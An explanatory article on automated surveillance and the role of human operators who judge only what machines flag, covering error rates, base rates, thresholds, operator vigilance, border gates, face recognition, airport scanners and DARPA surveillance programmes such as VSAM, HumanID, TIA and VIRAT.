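# Automated surveillance and people as second-level decision-makers

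## What a second-level decision-maker is

A second-level decision-maker is a person who judges only, or mainly, the people or things that a machine has already selected for attention. Examples include a border officer who talks to travellers an automatic gate has turned away, a guard who opens bags a scanner has marked, and a police officer who compares a passer-by with a photograph that face-recognition software has just sent to a phone.

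In January 2012, the European research project SAPIENT surveyed surveillance technology and the research behind it in *Smart Surveillance* (Bellanova, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2012). The paper argued that systems for verification, detection and monitoring already often involved automated decisions, and that many projects funded by the EU and by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, aimed for further automation. It predicted that people would so "increasingly be relegated to the role of second-level decisionmakers", with possible discomforts and harms for those subject to the systems.

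The prediction came from people assessing the technology, not building it or campaigning against it. Seven European institutes and universities ran SAPIENT, and their staff included lawyers, computer scientists and social scientists. According to CORDIS, the EU's public database of the research it funds, their job was to specify for policy-makers and developers how and when to use smart surveillance, and how to verify that it respects privacy. They worked from academic articles, policy documents, press stories and a list of 58 research projects, without observing work in control rooms. They therefore inferred how people's work would change from what funders wanted built. That inference could be wrong if the projects fail, no one buys the systems, or operators ignore the software.

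When the project ended, CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* repeated the sentence in the present tense (people "are increasingly relegated"). The only support it cites there is the 2012 survey, so the change of tense does not reflect a new observation.

"Second-level" can also mean either second in order or second in rank. An appeal court comes second in order but outranks the court before it. The legal chapter of the same SAPIENT report describes a hope that operators could have a similar role. The machine would select suspects first, so that an operator's prejudices could not determine the choice, and the operator would then guarantee a fair judgement of whatever the machine had spotted. The chapter doesn't share this hope. It calls human verification "just an instrument, and not the definitive solution", and argues for statistical checks on who gets selected. "Relegated" suggests the opposite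 role, in which the person comes later and matters less. Which meaning fits a given system depends on whether the person can overrule the machine and actually does so.

### Smart surveillance and its functions

An ordinary camera delivers pictures that somebody has to look at. Bellanova and colleagues used "smart surveillance" for systems that turn captured data, such as images, call logs or travel records, into descriptions of events that can be used to make automated or semi-automated decisions. Instead of an hour of video from a railway platform, the operator might get a one-line report that a bag has been alone by the stairs for four minutes. In their definition, one system's output can also feed another, so a camera's event description could start a database search before anyone has looked at anything. They also define these systems as meant to anticipate events as well as react to them.

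Three functions matter most for the prediction. Verification checks whether a person is who they claim to be. It is a one-to-one comparison, so a border gate can compare the traveller's face with the image on the passport's chip without searching a database. Detection finds a specified object, person or event, such as a weapon in a suitcase or a wanted face in a crowd. Finding a wanted face takes a one-to-many comparison, which SAPIENT lists separately as identification, but the officer who receives the result still has to judge a possible hit, as with any other detection. Monitoring continuously watches a place or person for anything that needs a response. It has the vaguest target of the three, because nobody can list in advance everything that might need a response.

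An alert is the machine's signal that a case should go to a person. Alerts mean different things across these functions. At a passport gate, nearly everyone is genuine and has cooperated with the check, so an alert means that an expected match failed. In a crowd, almost no one is wanted, so an alert means that the machine has found a match where none was expected. People in the crowd may not know that any comparison took place.

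### Who filters and who decides

In *Unblinking Eyes* (2012), the philosopher Kevin Macnish divides camera surveillance into two tasks, filtering the information and deciding what to do about what is left. An operator does both in manual surveillance, a computer does both in full automation, and in partial automation the computer filters and the operator decides. Macnish adds that the person has to be involved while the case is live, so an auditor who reviews decisions afterwards does not turn a fully automated system into a partial one.

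Other scales of automation grade how people and computers share the decision itself. Macnish's scale grades the filtering, which suits the second-level role better because that role consists of deciding cases that something else chose.

Partial automation comes in two forms. A blinkered operator sees only what the machine selects, so the screens stay dark until the software finds something suspicious. An unblinkered operator gets the same alerts but can still look at every screen. The difference matters most when the machine misses something, because only an unblinkered operator has any chance of noticing. It matters much less where human senses add little. For example, if a machine sniffs luggage for explosives and a guard waits for its alarm, an unrestricted view of the luggage would not help the guard smell explosives.

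Macnish warns that an unblinkered operator who trusts the software may stop noticing threats it does not recognise, despite being free to look for them. At that point the operator is blinkered in practice. The definition at the top includes "only, or mainly" because a blinkered operator judges only what the machine has selected, while an unblinkered one can drift into judging mainly that.

### Errors, and where they happen

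A false positive is an alert about someone or something that is not the target. A false negative is a target that the system lets pass. Both depend on what the target is, and organisations can be vague about that. Macnish gives the example of an airport system meant to catch "terrorists". This could mean people about to destroy an aircraft, or any terrorist who is travelling, including one on the way to visit his mother. Under the first definition, letting through a terrorist who is only visiting his mother is not a false negative.

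The same set of interviews can produce different numbers of false positives, depending on what a surveillance programme is for. In SPOT, officers of the US Transportation Security Administration watched passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception, with no software filtering passengers for them. Between May 2004 and August 2008, they observed an estimated 2 billion passengers, sent 151,943 to secondary screening and interviewed 14,104. The interviews led to 1,083 arrests, none for terrorism. If SPOT existed to catch terrorists, all 14,104 interviews were false positives. If it also existed to catch other criminals, which its stated purpose allowed, the figure falls to 13,021.

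Errors also differ in weight according to where in the process they fall. Macnish sketches an airport with five stages:

1. Camera operators look for suspicious people.
2. They take a longer look at those they have picked out.
3. Staff on the ground observe whoever remains.
4. Staff take some of these people aside for interview.
5. They arrest them or let them go.

Suppose the first stage flags 1,000 innocent people and the second keeps 500 of them. The other 500 were non-final false positives, errors at an intermediate stage that a later stage corrected. They lost some privacy, and most will never know it. The harm is much greater for people who are interviewed, because they lose time and probably feel harassed. An innocent person whom staff then arrest is a final false positive. A designer may reasonably accept many non-final false positives, because a first stage that flags more people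 misses fewer real targets.

When one stage misses a real target, nobody at later stages of that system sees the person, so the miss is normally final unless a separate system catches it. A second-level decision-maker can therefore correct the machine's false positives, but a blinkered one, who sees only the people the machine flags, cannot correct its false negatives.

### Thresholds and base rates

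Many of these machines compute a score, such as how closely two faces resemble each other. If the score is above a threshold, the machine raises an alert or, at a passport gate, accepts the match. In a system that looks for wanted people, raising the threshold flags fewer innocent lookalikes but also misses more wanted people whom the camera caught in bad light. Lowering it has the opposite effect. As long as the scores of the two groups overlap, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error. Whoever sets the threshold also determines how many cases the person downstream will have to judge.

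How many of those cases are real depends heavily on the base rate, the share of real targets among all the people or things examined. In a hypothetical but plausible system, a million people walk past a camera, and 50 of them are wanted. The software finds 90% of the wanted people and wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else. That gives 45 true alerts and about 100 false ones (0.01% of 999,950), so about 31% of the 145 alerts are correct.

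In general, if *b* is the base rate, *h* the share of targets the machine finds and *f* the share of non-targets it wrongly flags, then

share of alerts that are right = *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Even with the same software and the same *h* and *f*, the share of alerts that are right depends heavily on how many wanted people are in the crowd. If the same crowd contains 500 wanted people, about 82% of alerts are right. If it contains 5, only about 4% are. A seller can therefore truthfully advertise an error rate of 0.01%, counted per passer-by, while a critic truthfully objects that more than two thirds of the alerts are wrong.

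If a person then checks each alert before anyone acts on it and keeps 90% of the true ones, the result depends on how many of the false ones they reject.

| | True alerts left | False alerts left | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 45 | 100 | 31% |
| Checker rejects 80% of false alerts | 40.5 | 20 | 67% |
| Checker rejects 20% of false alerts | 40.5 | 80 | 34% |

(The half person is an average over many such crowds.)

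The table's results can be worked out using odds. The machine produces true and false alerts in the ratio 45 to 100. Checking multiplies that ratio by the share of true alerts kept, divided by the share of false alerts kept. This factor is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, for the stricter checker and 0.9/0.8, barely more than 1, for the laxer one. A checker who kept 90% of all alerts, true and false alike, would leave the ratio unchanged. To improve it, a checker must reject a larger share of false alerts than of true ones, so being present or being right about most true alerts isn't enough.

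That may be harder than it sounds, because the false alerts are the hundred people in a million who look most like somebody on the list to the software, and some of them will fool a person too. Checking also loses some of the wanted people. Both checkers reject 4.5 of the 45 the machine had found, on top of the 5 it missed, so the whole system catches about 81% of the wanted people, compared with 90% for the machine alone.

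Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other available information contradicts it. It could be one reason a checker in the example rejects 20% of false alerts rather than 80%.

### Three views of the arrangement

One view is that machines should make the first judgement, and the research programmes in the SAPIENT survey aimed to make this possible. People watching screens get tired, which software does not, and they bring their own ideas about who looks suspicious. On this view, software can at least apply the same criteria to everybody, leaving people to deal with the few cases that need them.

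Macnish argues that the computer should filter, but a person must stay in the process while it runs. With the software of 2012, Macnish thought that person should usually be unblinkered. Better software would shift the preference towards blinkered operators, but on this argument it would not justify removing the operator.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, takes a third, sceptical view of this arrangement. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), it argues that adding a person does not by itself produce better decisions and can serve to deflect responsibility for bad ones. If operators accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, even if a person signs it. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for human decisions made under this kind of influence. It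 would keep the person, but proposes that where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation using it should treat the system as if it ran on its own and build real oversight around it.

These views differ on four questions. The first is whether human checkers catch the machine's mistakes. Partial automation depends on their doing so, and the distrustful view is that they mostly don't. The second is how many alerts are right in actual use, and what happens to people when they are wrong. A low share of correct alerts might be tolerable if errors lead only to a second glance, but much less so if they lead to a police stop. The third is how it feels to be watched first by a machine and only then, perhaps, by a person. SAPIENT predicted discomfort, but someone might equally prefer a camera because it has no personal interest in them. The fourth is whether the law can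 guarantee that the human decision is a real one, since outsiders can usually see only that a person was there.

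## How automation changes the watcher's job

In a camera control room without automation, operators spend most of their shift filtering footage. The criminologists Norris and Armstrong, in *CCTV and the Social Structuring of Surveillance*, calculated that a city-centre system with 20 cameras takes about 43 million pictures a day. Operators can look at only a small fraction of these, so what they notice depends on how they choose where to look.

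### The manual control room

Macnish collected staffing figures in *Unblinking Eyes*. In 2007, Glasgow had eight operators for 420 monitors, or about 50 each. In 2011, two operators in the English town of Corby watched up to 67 cameras at a time, and a single employee in Worcester had up to 100 monitors. Some later ratios were more extreme. The Royal Borough of Greenwich's *CCTV annual performance report 2016 to 2017* lists 721 cameras in the London borough and an average of 2.5 operators per shift, or 288 cameras per operator.

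One person can follow at most ten screens, and only superficially, according to field observations cited in the National Institute of Justice's *Expert Panel Creates Investment Road Map to Guide Development* (2019). The institute, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, says people can concentrate closely on only one screen at a time. Even following ten screens, Worcester's operator would have been ignoring 90 of 100 monitors at any moment. Donald notes in *Optimal Characteristics of Inserted Graphic Objects in Stimulating CCTV Operator Vigilance* that the few studies of operators at work found they often turn to other tasks. An operator watching the right screen can still miss an odd event while concentrating on another detail, which psychologists call inattentional blindness, or miss a large change that happens during a blink or while the camera turns.

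Greenwich's report suggests that, under these conditions, extra cameras are mostly useful for recording things for people to look up later. Over the nine years it covers, the number of cameras more than quadrupled. Arrests credited to the cameras fell from 314 a year to 294, while the number of evidence disks the control room gave the police rose from 250 to 676. Crime levels and police numbers also affect these figures.

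Norris and Armstrong studied how operators choose whom to watch. Between May 1995 and April 1996, observers shadowed 25 operators in three British control rooms for 592 hours. They recorded 888 targeted observations, in which an operator followed a person or group for more than a minute or someone outside the room, such as the police, had asked for the surveillance. Men made up 93% of the main targets and teenagers 39%. Operators had no obvious reason for 36% of the surveillance, as the person had done nothing suspicious and was not a known offender. That share was 65% for teenagers and 21% for people over 30. It was 68% for black people and 35% for white people.

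In one case, two operators saw a young black man and a friend exchange a piece of paper and a handshake, and suspected a drug deal. They tracked the man into a clothes shop and kept a camera on the door in case he ran out with stolen goods, but he worked there.

The police set some of these criteria. In one control room, the police officer who set up the scheme told both shifts to give priority to black youths, so most of the cameras went practically unmonitored. In another, the police had ruled out using the cameras against traffic offences, which protected older and richer offenders from attention.

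The watching led to 45 police deployments, about one every 13 hours, and 12 incidents ended in arrest. Teenagers were 18% of those arrested, less than half their share of the targets. Black people were 32% of the targets and 9% of those arrested, but that 9% can only be one or two people, so the comparison with arrests is weak. The evidence about whom operators watched is much stronger because it comes from hundreds of cases. However, the observers had to judge what counted as an obvious reason for watching someone, and nobody counted who was on the street.

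People still watch some surveillance footage live. Enfield Council's *Enfield public safety centre annual performance report 2025 to 2026* describes a London control room that runs around the clock with three operators and a supervisor.

### Does attention fail after 20 minutes?

Companies that sell video software often justify it by claiming that people watching video soon lose attention. Dash Door's *Enhancing human attention span with HD Analytics* claims that after 20 minutes, guards watching a video scene miss up to 95% of all activity. *Self-Learning Video Analytics* (2023), a brochure from the camera maker Avigilon, has a graph of attention falling over half an hour. Both cite a 1999 publication by Mary Green. The IAHSS Foundation's *Physical and Psychological Limitations*, written for security staff, uses nearly the same wording as Green but credits it to Rhodes.

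Green's publication is a guide to security technology for American schools, available from the US Office of Justice Programs. Green describes experiments about 20 years earlier at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, in which people watched monitors for several hours a day, looking for particular events. Green writes that most people's attention had fallen "to well below acceptable levels" after 20 minutes. The passage is nearly worthless as evidence for a precise limit because it doesn't give the number of participants, their scores, a definition of "acceptable" or a reference to the experiments. It also doesn't contain the 95% figure.

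The evidence that attention declines is better. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer that moved around a blank clock face once a second, and to press a key on the rare occasions when it jumped twice the usual distance. They caught far fewer jumps in the second half-hour than in the first, and the decline was gradual after that. *Vigilance* (See, 2014), a later review from Sandia itself, reports that in experiments like this the decline is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. So 20 minutes is a reasonable estimate of when performance levels off in a laboratory, but these experiments don't show that guards miss nearly everything after that.

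Results from more realistic work are mixed. See describes a study in which 42 working camera operators watched 90 minutes of video from diamond-processing plants. About 23% lost concentration in the first half-hour, 60% in the second and 50% in the third, so attention fluctuated rather than steadily declining. In another study, of staff who identified aircraft entering Canadian airspace, performance worsened over time only on the midnight shift.

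Airport screeners may be able to concentrate for longer than the 20 minutes that EU rules let them review X-ray images before a break or a different task. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) found no decline in performance over 60 minutes of simulated screening, with or without breaks, and noted that the limit lacks clear evidence. Based on a four-month field study, CASRA (2023), a Swiss research centre for security screening, suggested that 30 to 40 minutes is feasible if screeners can stop early when their concentration drops.

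*Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers* (Speed, Silva and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes searching from vigilance, which likely explains the difference. A screener searches a still image and controls how to go through it, while someone on a vigilance task waits for something to happen in a scene they don't control. If this explanation is right, automation could make the watcher's attention last longer by replacing hours of waiting with a series of cases to examine. Cases would have to arrive fairly often, because an operator who gets one alert a night is still waiting for a rare signal.

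### Passport gates

At an automatic border gate, the traveller puts a passport on a reader. The machine reads the printed page and the chip, checks the chip's digital signature to detect tampering, and searches for the traveller in police and immigration databases. A camera photographs the traveller's face, and software scores how closely it resembles the photograph on the chip. The gate opens if the document is sound, the databases show no reason to stop the traveller, and the score is above the threshold. Otherwise, the traveller goes to an officer.

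An officer usually supervises several gates at once, using a screen that shows each traveller's face, the passport photo and the reason for any refusal. The officer can overrule a refusal after looking at the passport and asking questions, and has time to do so because the traveller is still waiting to cross the border. Overruling an acceptance is much harder, because the officer has only a few seconds to notice that someone walking through one of the gates is not the person in the passport.

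These gates are now common at large airports, and Britain alone has more than 270. In October 2025, the EU began recording the faces and fingerprints of short-stay visitors from outside the EU in its Entry/Exit System, so border machines will have a stored image to compare with each visitor's face when they return.

### Wanted faces in a crowd

Live face recognition starts with a watchlist, which holds photographs of people the police or another authority want to find. Software detects each face that passes the camera, turns it into a list of numbers and compares it with every entry on the watchlist. If a similarity score is above the threshold, the software sends staff an alert with both pictures.

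British police call the step after an alert "adjudication". The College of Policing's *Terminology* defines it as a human assessment of the alert, in which an officer on the street, with help from the system's operator if needed, decides whether to engage further with the person. The officer has to consider the person's appearance, the system and the surroundings, which could mean allowing for bad light or a face half turned away.

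The officer may not have long to decide. Macnish cites an average walking speed in Canada of 84 metres a minute, at which a person covers 14 metres in ten seconds. This is why College of Policing guidance on measuring a system's performance includes the time it takes to generate an alert, as well as two measures of accuracy. If the officer stops the person, there is more time to compare faces and ask for a name, but a mistaken stop has by then already done an innocent person some harm.

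An officer can reject any alert but has practically no way to notice when the system misses someone. The officer is unblinkered, in Macnish's terms, because they can see everyone in the street, but this makes little difference here because nobody can memorise a watchlist of hundreds or thousands of faces.

The arrangement is spreading beyond police vans. Computer Weekly reports that London's Metropolitan Police has installed fixed cameras in Croydon that officers can monitor remotely. A remote operator has only the pictures, so an officer on the spot has to supply any other information. Immigration officers are also adopting the technology. The Home Office's *IE LFR SOP V1.0* (2025), the first procedure for using it in British immigration enforcement, divides the work between a command team, an operator, engagement officers and system engineers. The department had issued a second version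 by February 2026.

### Airport scanners

An airport screener's role depends on what is being scanned. Screeners have traditionally looked at an image of every cabin bag. Software can draw a frame around anything that resembles an explosive or a weapon, but the screener still sees the rest of the image and can send the bag for a search even if the software has marked nothing. The screener can also stop the belt to study an image for longer, but this makes the queue grow.

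Large airports often use a machine to examine every checked bag first. It clears most of them without anyone looking at an image. A screener in another room sees only the rest, and so can't catch a bag that the machine has wrongly cleared. The screener can clear a bag that the machine has flagged, usually within the short time before the conveyor reaches the point where suspect bags leave the main line.

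Many body scanners now show the officer a generic outline of a person with a box over the suspect area, instead of an image of the passenger's body. This protects the passenger's privacy, but the officer cannot judge from the scan whether the alert is sensible and can find out only by searching that part of the body.

This equipment is routine at large airports in Europe and North America. Some checkpoints also use the software to test screeners. Donald describes threat image projection, which inserts a fake weapon into the image of a real bag. Screeners cannot know in advance which threats are real, so they have a reason to keep looking. Their employer also learns how many fakes they miss.

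### Cameras that report objects and behaviour

Camera software that reports events needs a definition of each event. The simplest definitions combine an object, a place and a length of time, such as a vehicle that stays in a marked zone for more than 60 seconds. When the software detects an event, it typically sends the operator a labelled picture or short clip. The operator can dismiss the alert, watch the live camera for longer or send somebody. In most control rooms the operator can still view the other cameras, and so is not formally limited to what the software reports.

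An event is harder to define when it depends on what people intend. Macnish describes software that raises an alarm when somebody bends down beside a car for some time. The person might be breaking in, stroking a dog or tying a shoelace. Norris and Armstrong give almost the same example for human operators, who also treated a youth crouching by a car as a possible thief. But an operator has the advantage of being able to keep watching to see what the person is doing.

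An unattended bag is another hard case, because a traveller may have left it with a friend. Jan Sochman and David Hogg, whose research Macnish describes, tried to solve this by identifying which people in a crowd are together. Their model assumes that forces pull each walker towards a destination and companions, and push them away from strangers and obstacles. If a companion of the owner stays near the bag, the software does not raise an alert. Macnish points out that walking speeds and personal space vary with culture, age and sex (the average walking speed in Riyadh is 65 metres a minute, well below Canada's), so a model fitted to one population could give wrong results for another.

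Some of the old criteria for suspicion reappear in plans for the new systems. In the 1990s, operators zoomed in on four boys leaving a toy shop to look for bulges under their clothes. The 15 experts the National Institute of Justice consulted in 2017 wanted software to recognise signs of a concealed weapon, such as a bulging pocket. They wanted the software to trigger alerts and people to decide how to respond.

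It is hard to say how many cameras report events in this way in 2025 and 2026, because the function is often a setting in ordinary camera software. Few independent studies have examined its use. The University of Hull's *CCTV operators* (2020) found no empirical criminological research on newer kinds of intelligent camera, such as those with autonomous motion detection.

### How the threshold sets the workload

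A change in the threshold can add hours of work. At a passport gate, a stricter threshold means more refusals. Suppose 10,000 genuine travellers use the gates in a day, and an officer spends one minute on each refusal. If the gates wrongly refuse 2% of travellers, the 200 refusals take a little over three hours. At 5%, the 500 refusals take more than eight hours.

With a watchlist, a looser threshold adds work. At two minutes each, the 145 alerts from the earlier example of a million passers-by take just under five hours to check. If a looser threshold raises the false alert rate from 0.01% to 0.1%, the system produces more than 1,000 alerts, which take about 35 hours to check. Unless the organisation hires more people, staff have to spend less time on each alert or leave some unchecked.

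A benchmark from the UK Home Office took this cost into account. i-LIDS, launched in 2006, was a library of test video for software that reports events, such as a bag left on an underground platform or a person between two security fences. An alert counted as correct only if it came within ten seconds of the start of the event. The Home Office's *i-LIDS User Guide* (2009) distinguishes two roles. In live alerting, a person has to deal with each alert as it comes. In recording, an alert only makes the system save video for later analysis, so a false alarm matters less. The guide scores systems with this formula:

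F1 = (*α* + 1)*rp* / (*r* + *αp*)

Here *r* is recall, the share of real events that the software reports, and *p* is precision, the share of its alerts that are right. The recall bias *α* sets how much recall counts relative to precision, and it is higher for recording than for live alerting. In the guide's own example of live alerting for parked vehicles, *r* is 0.40, *p* is 0.80 and *α* is 0.55, so

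F1 = (1.55 × 0.40 × 0.80) / (0.40 + 0.55 × 0.80) = 0.496 / 0.84 = 0.59.

We can compare this cautious system with an eager one that has the two values swapped, with a recall of 0.80 and a precision of 0.40. The last column uses an *α* of 2, chosen only to illustrate a recording role.

| | Real events reported, out of 100 | False alarms | Score with *α* = 0.55 | Score with *α* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
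| Cautious system | 40 | 10 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Eager system | 80 | 120 | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The eager system finds twice as many events as the cautious one, but it produces 200 alerts instead of 50. For live alerting, the formula ranks the cautious system higher, even though it misses 60 events out of 100, because the eager one would take up so much of the operator's time. Any *α* above 1 reverses the ranking.

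The score is an imperfect guide to real workloads. Each set of test video lasted about 24 hours, and actors staged many of the events in it. Abandoned bags are much rarer on a real platform, so a larger share of the same software's alarms would be false there. The makers tried to include realistic distractions, such as foxes, rabbits, bats and insects on the camera. The Home Office stopped distributing the video in November 2014, according to the web page for its *Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems (i-LIDS) User Guide* (2011), but the testing company BRE continued to offer evaluations for the zone between fences.

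Too many alerts can also make people stop responding to them. See lists a 2010 case in which nurses at a Boston hospital tuned out alarms for 20 minutes while a patient's heart slowed and stopped. In 2012, three protesters set off alarms as they broke into a storage site for enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, but the guards took more than two hours to detect the breach.

### When a language model reviews the alerts first

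Newer video systems add another stage between the camera and the operator. A detector still raises the first alert, for example that somebody is near a fence. The system then sends video frames to a language model that can process images and asks it a question in ordinary words, such as whether the person is climbing the fence or walking past it. The model returns a short description and a verdict, and depending on the verdict, the system closes the alert or sends it to an operator with the description attached. The wording of the question, along with the threshold, now affects which alerts reach the operator. Asking about people who "loiter" will select different cases from asking about people who stay for ten minutes.

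Ambient.ai, which sells AI software for security cameras, argues for this kind of division of labour in *The Human Ceiling*, with software doing all the continuous watching and people "elevated" to judgement, escalation and response. SAPIENT expected people to be "relegated" to a similar role. The company bases its case partly on the 20-minute claim, citing both Mackworth and the 1999 guide.

Suppose a language model screens the alerts from the eager system in the table, closing 80% of the 120 false ones and 5% of the 80 true ones. The operator then gets 100 alerts instead of 200, and 76% of them are right instead of 40%. But the model has also closed four alerts about real events, and the detector had already missed 20 others. Nobody will find out about those four unless somebody regularly checks a sample of the closed alerts. The operator also judges cases that two machines have already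 selected, and may read the model's description before looking at the video.

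## What DARPA and its successors set out to automate

DARPA's case for automating surveillance has mostly been about the cost of labour. Cameras are cheap compared with the people needed to watch them, so nobody watches most of the video until after a burglary or other incident, when it is too late to prevent it. Collins, Lipton and colleagues (2000) made this argument for shops and car parks as well as battlefields in *A System for Video Surveillance and Monitoring*.

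DARPA's *Video and Image Retrieval and Analysis Tool (VIRAT)* (2008), a call for research proposals, applied the argument to drones. The military was assigning several analysts to a single live feed of a busy town, each with a part of the picture and a list of things to look for. Analysts were scarce, and DARPA expected future airborne cameras to cover more than 25 square kilometres each.

All the video programmes below proposed roughly the same remedy, in which a machine watches and a person acts on what it finds. They differ in what the machine looks for and how far they got. Most produced promises and test scores, but far fewer led to something soldiers or analysts used.

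### One operator for a whole campus

From 1997 to 1999, Carnegie Mellon University and the Sarnoff Corporation, a research company, built Video Surveillance and Monitoring (VSAM) for DARPA to let one person monitor a large area. *Video Surveillance and Monitoring*, from the university's Robotics Institute, describes the system as meant for places where human watching is "too costly, too dangerous, or otherwise impractical". The test site was the university's campus, which had 14 of the project's cameras by autumn 1999.

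A computer attached to each camera first looked for movement. It compared the brightness *I* of each pixel *x* in frame *n* with the same pixel in the two previous frames, and counted the pixel as moving if both differences exceeded a threshold *T*:

|*I*ₙ(*x*) − *I*ₙ₋₁(*x*)| > *T*ₙ(*x*) and |*I*ₙ(*x*) − *I*ₙ₋₂(*x*)| > *T*ₙ(*x*)

The threshold was about five times the pixel's usual variation, so a pixel that often flickered needed a bigger change to count as moving. The software then grouped moving pixels into objects and followed each one from frame to frame. It ignored objects that only moved back and forth, such as swaying branches, because people and cars usually move from one place to another. It classified each remaining object as a person, a group or a vehicle.

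Instead of video, the control room received a description of about 50 bytes for each object. The operator saw symbols moving on a map and could mark an area and choose which objects and events there should trigger an alert. The operator could also call up live video from one camera at a time. Collins and colleagues thought this was much better than two dozen screens of raw video, which they said would virtually guarantee that operators ignored information.

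In a test on 1,082 samples, the software classified 96.9% correctly, including more than 99% of single people and vehicles. But it rejected only 31 of the 48 false alarms in the sample, such as trees blowing in the wind. On a windy day, when branches may far outnumber people, the operator would see a much higher error rate than in this test. A second classifier, which could tell vans from trucks and recognise FedEx vans and police cars, was about 90% accurate in sunny or cloudy weather. It did not work well in rain or snow, early in the morning or late in the evening.

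All these scores measure the software's performance. The milestones for the project's three yearly demonstrations include no measure of how well the operator did, even though the project aimed to let one operator monitor a large area effectively. In November 1999, the team delivered some of its camera-processing units to Fort Benning, an army base in Georgia.

### Recognising people at a distance

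The VSAM team wanted software to eventually recognise individuals, such as "Fred Smith". Human Identification at a Distance (HumanID), which DARPA started in 2000 and planned to finish in 2004, worked on this directly. According to DARPA's *Human ID at a Distance (HumanID)*, it was to work at up to 150 metres and give guards at military sites early warning of terrorists and criminals. DARPA's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) adds that it should work at any hour and in any weather, on people who did not cooperate and might be in disguise.

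One system in the DARPA programme detected people between 6 and 46 metres away and zoomed in on their faces. Other teams worked on recognising people by their irises or the way they walk, and DARPA planned to combine the most promising methods. DARPA reported that the programme had halved the error rate for frontal indoor photographs in two years.

HumanID co-sponsored a 2002 test of face-recognition products. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that at a false accept rate of 1%, the best system verified 90% of people from indoor images but only 50% from outdoor images. At those outdoor rates, a guard post that compared 10,000 strangers with one wanted face would get about 100 false matches and have an even chance of recognising the wanted person.

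Results for gait recognition varied even more. The Associated Press reported that a Pentagon-funded radar at the Georgia Institute of Technology identified people by their gait 80 to 95% of the time. HumanID also set researchers a standard challenge using video of people walking. A simple baseline program identified 78% of the people in the easiest experiment and 3% in the hardest. Changing the surface people walked on, or filming them again months later, made the task much harder.

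In 2003 DARPA told Congress that improvements from HumanID were going into the next generation of commercial face-recognition systems. It also planned a follow-up, Activity, Recognition and Monitoring, which would distinguish normal activities from suspicious ones, such as loitering near a military site or observing it. DARPA asked for $5.5 million for the first year.

### Total Information Awareness

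In January 2002, after the September 11 attacks, DARPA put HumanID and several other programmes under a new Information Awareness Office. The office's central programme, Total Information Awareness (TIA), was mainly about databases, but DARPA justified it much as it justified automated video. DARPA argued that there was far more information than people could consider unaided, so machines would do the "lower-level data manipulation tasks" and leave analysts more time for work that needs human judgement.

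The software was meant to extract relationships between people, places and events from texts such as intelligence messages and news reports. It would compare the resulting network with patterns that might indicate preparations for an attack, and alert an analyst to a partial match. DARPA wanted warnings within an hour of a triggering event, and patterns that covered at least 90% of known foreign terrorist attacks.

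That 90% target sets no limit on false positives. A pattern as loose as "bought a plane ticket" would cover a great many hijackings, along with millions of ordinary passengers. DARPA recognised the problem. Part of the research aimed to distinguish real threats from legitimate activities that looked similar, and DARPA's report to Congress said the search tools would have to prove accurate before anyone deployed them.

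Congress ended the programme before this could happen. It had already restricted TIA's use against American citizens and demanded the report, which DARPA delivered in May 2003. DARPA also changed "Total" to "Terrorism" in the name, because the old name had made some people think the system would compile dossiers on US citizens. In September, House and Senate negotiators removed the funding and ordered the office to close immediately.

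In Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), they explained only that they were "concerned about the activities" of the office. Senator Ron Wyden, who had led much of the opposition, raised more specific objections, though these too did not depend on how well the software worked. In a statement from the Office of Senator Ron Wyden (2003), he objected that TIA could seriously affect Americans' privacy and civil liberties. He also cited the discovery that the DARPA office was funding a website for betting on terrorist strikes, according to Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* (2003).

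The ban had a large exception for intelligence agencies, which could still use "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" against terrorism if the work took place wholly overseas or was directed wholly against people who were not US citizens. The list of projects that DARPA itself could continue left out both HumanID and its planned follow-up.

### From city streets to drone video

DARPA's work on video continued outside that office. Combat Zones That See, from 2003, was for soldiers fighting in cities. Its call for proposals, which Williscroft quotes in *Combat Zones that ‘See’ Everything*, described thousands of cameras, and software that would reduce the number of people needed to watch the footage. The software would follow vehicles from camera to camera over "city-sized distances" and analyse how they moved.

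This was a big step up from VSAM, whose cameras had followed one vehicle for about 400 metres. At each handover from one camera to the next, the software has to find the vehicle again and may pick the wrong one. If each handover succeeded 95% of the time, about 36% of tracks would still be on the right vehicle after 20 handovers (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). An analyst who sees only the finished track on a map can't tell where the software switched vehicles.

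DARPA launched VIRAT in 2008 to develop software that would recognise what people and vehicles did in video from Predators and other aircraft. Its list of activities included digging, shooting, evading a checkpoint, shaking hands and kissing. DARPA excluded face recognition and all other biometrics. The video was too coarse to identify individuals anyway, since a pixel typically covered 20 to 30 centimetres of ground.

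An analyst might want to find every car that makes a U-turn. VIRAT would raise an alert whenever it detected a U-turn on a live feed. It would also search thousands of hours of archived video within minutes and rank the results. The analyst could then mark results as right or wrong, and the software would use these examples to refine the search.

False alarms mattered less in recorded video than on a live feed, as in the Home Office's i-LIDS benchmark. An archive search lists the most likely results first, and the analyst decides how far down to read.

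The builders' best argument is for archive search, which takes little away from the analyst. DARPA wrote that people reviewed very few archived videos, so even a mediocre search could show them things they would otherwise never have seen. Live alerts involve more of a trade-off, because DARPA wanted them to let analysts do other tasks at the same time. In practice, this would make the analysts blinkered, in Macnish's sense, even though they could still look at the whole feed.

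Bellanova and colleagues wrote that in all the projects they examined, software did the identifying, monitoring or tracking, while people were "sometimes consulted in a second step". That is accurate about who sees each case first, but in VIRAT, as in VSAM, a person had already chosen what the machine should look for. An analyst who writes the query, corrects the results and judges the alerts has considerably more control than a guard who gets alerts from a system somebody else set up.

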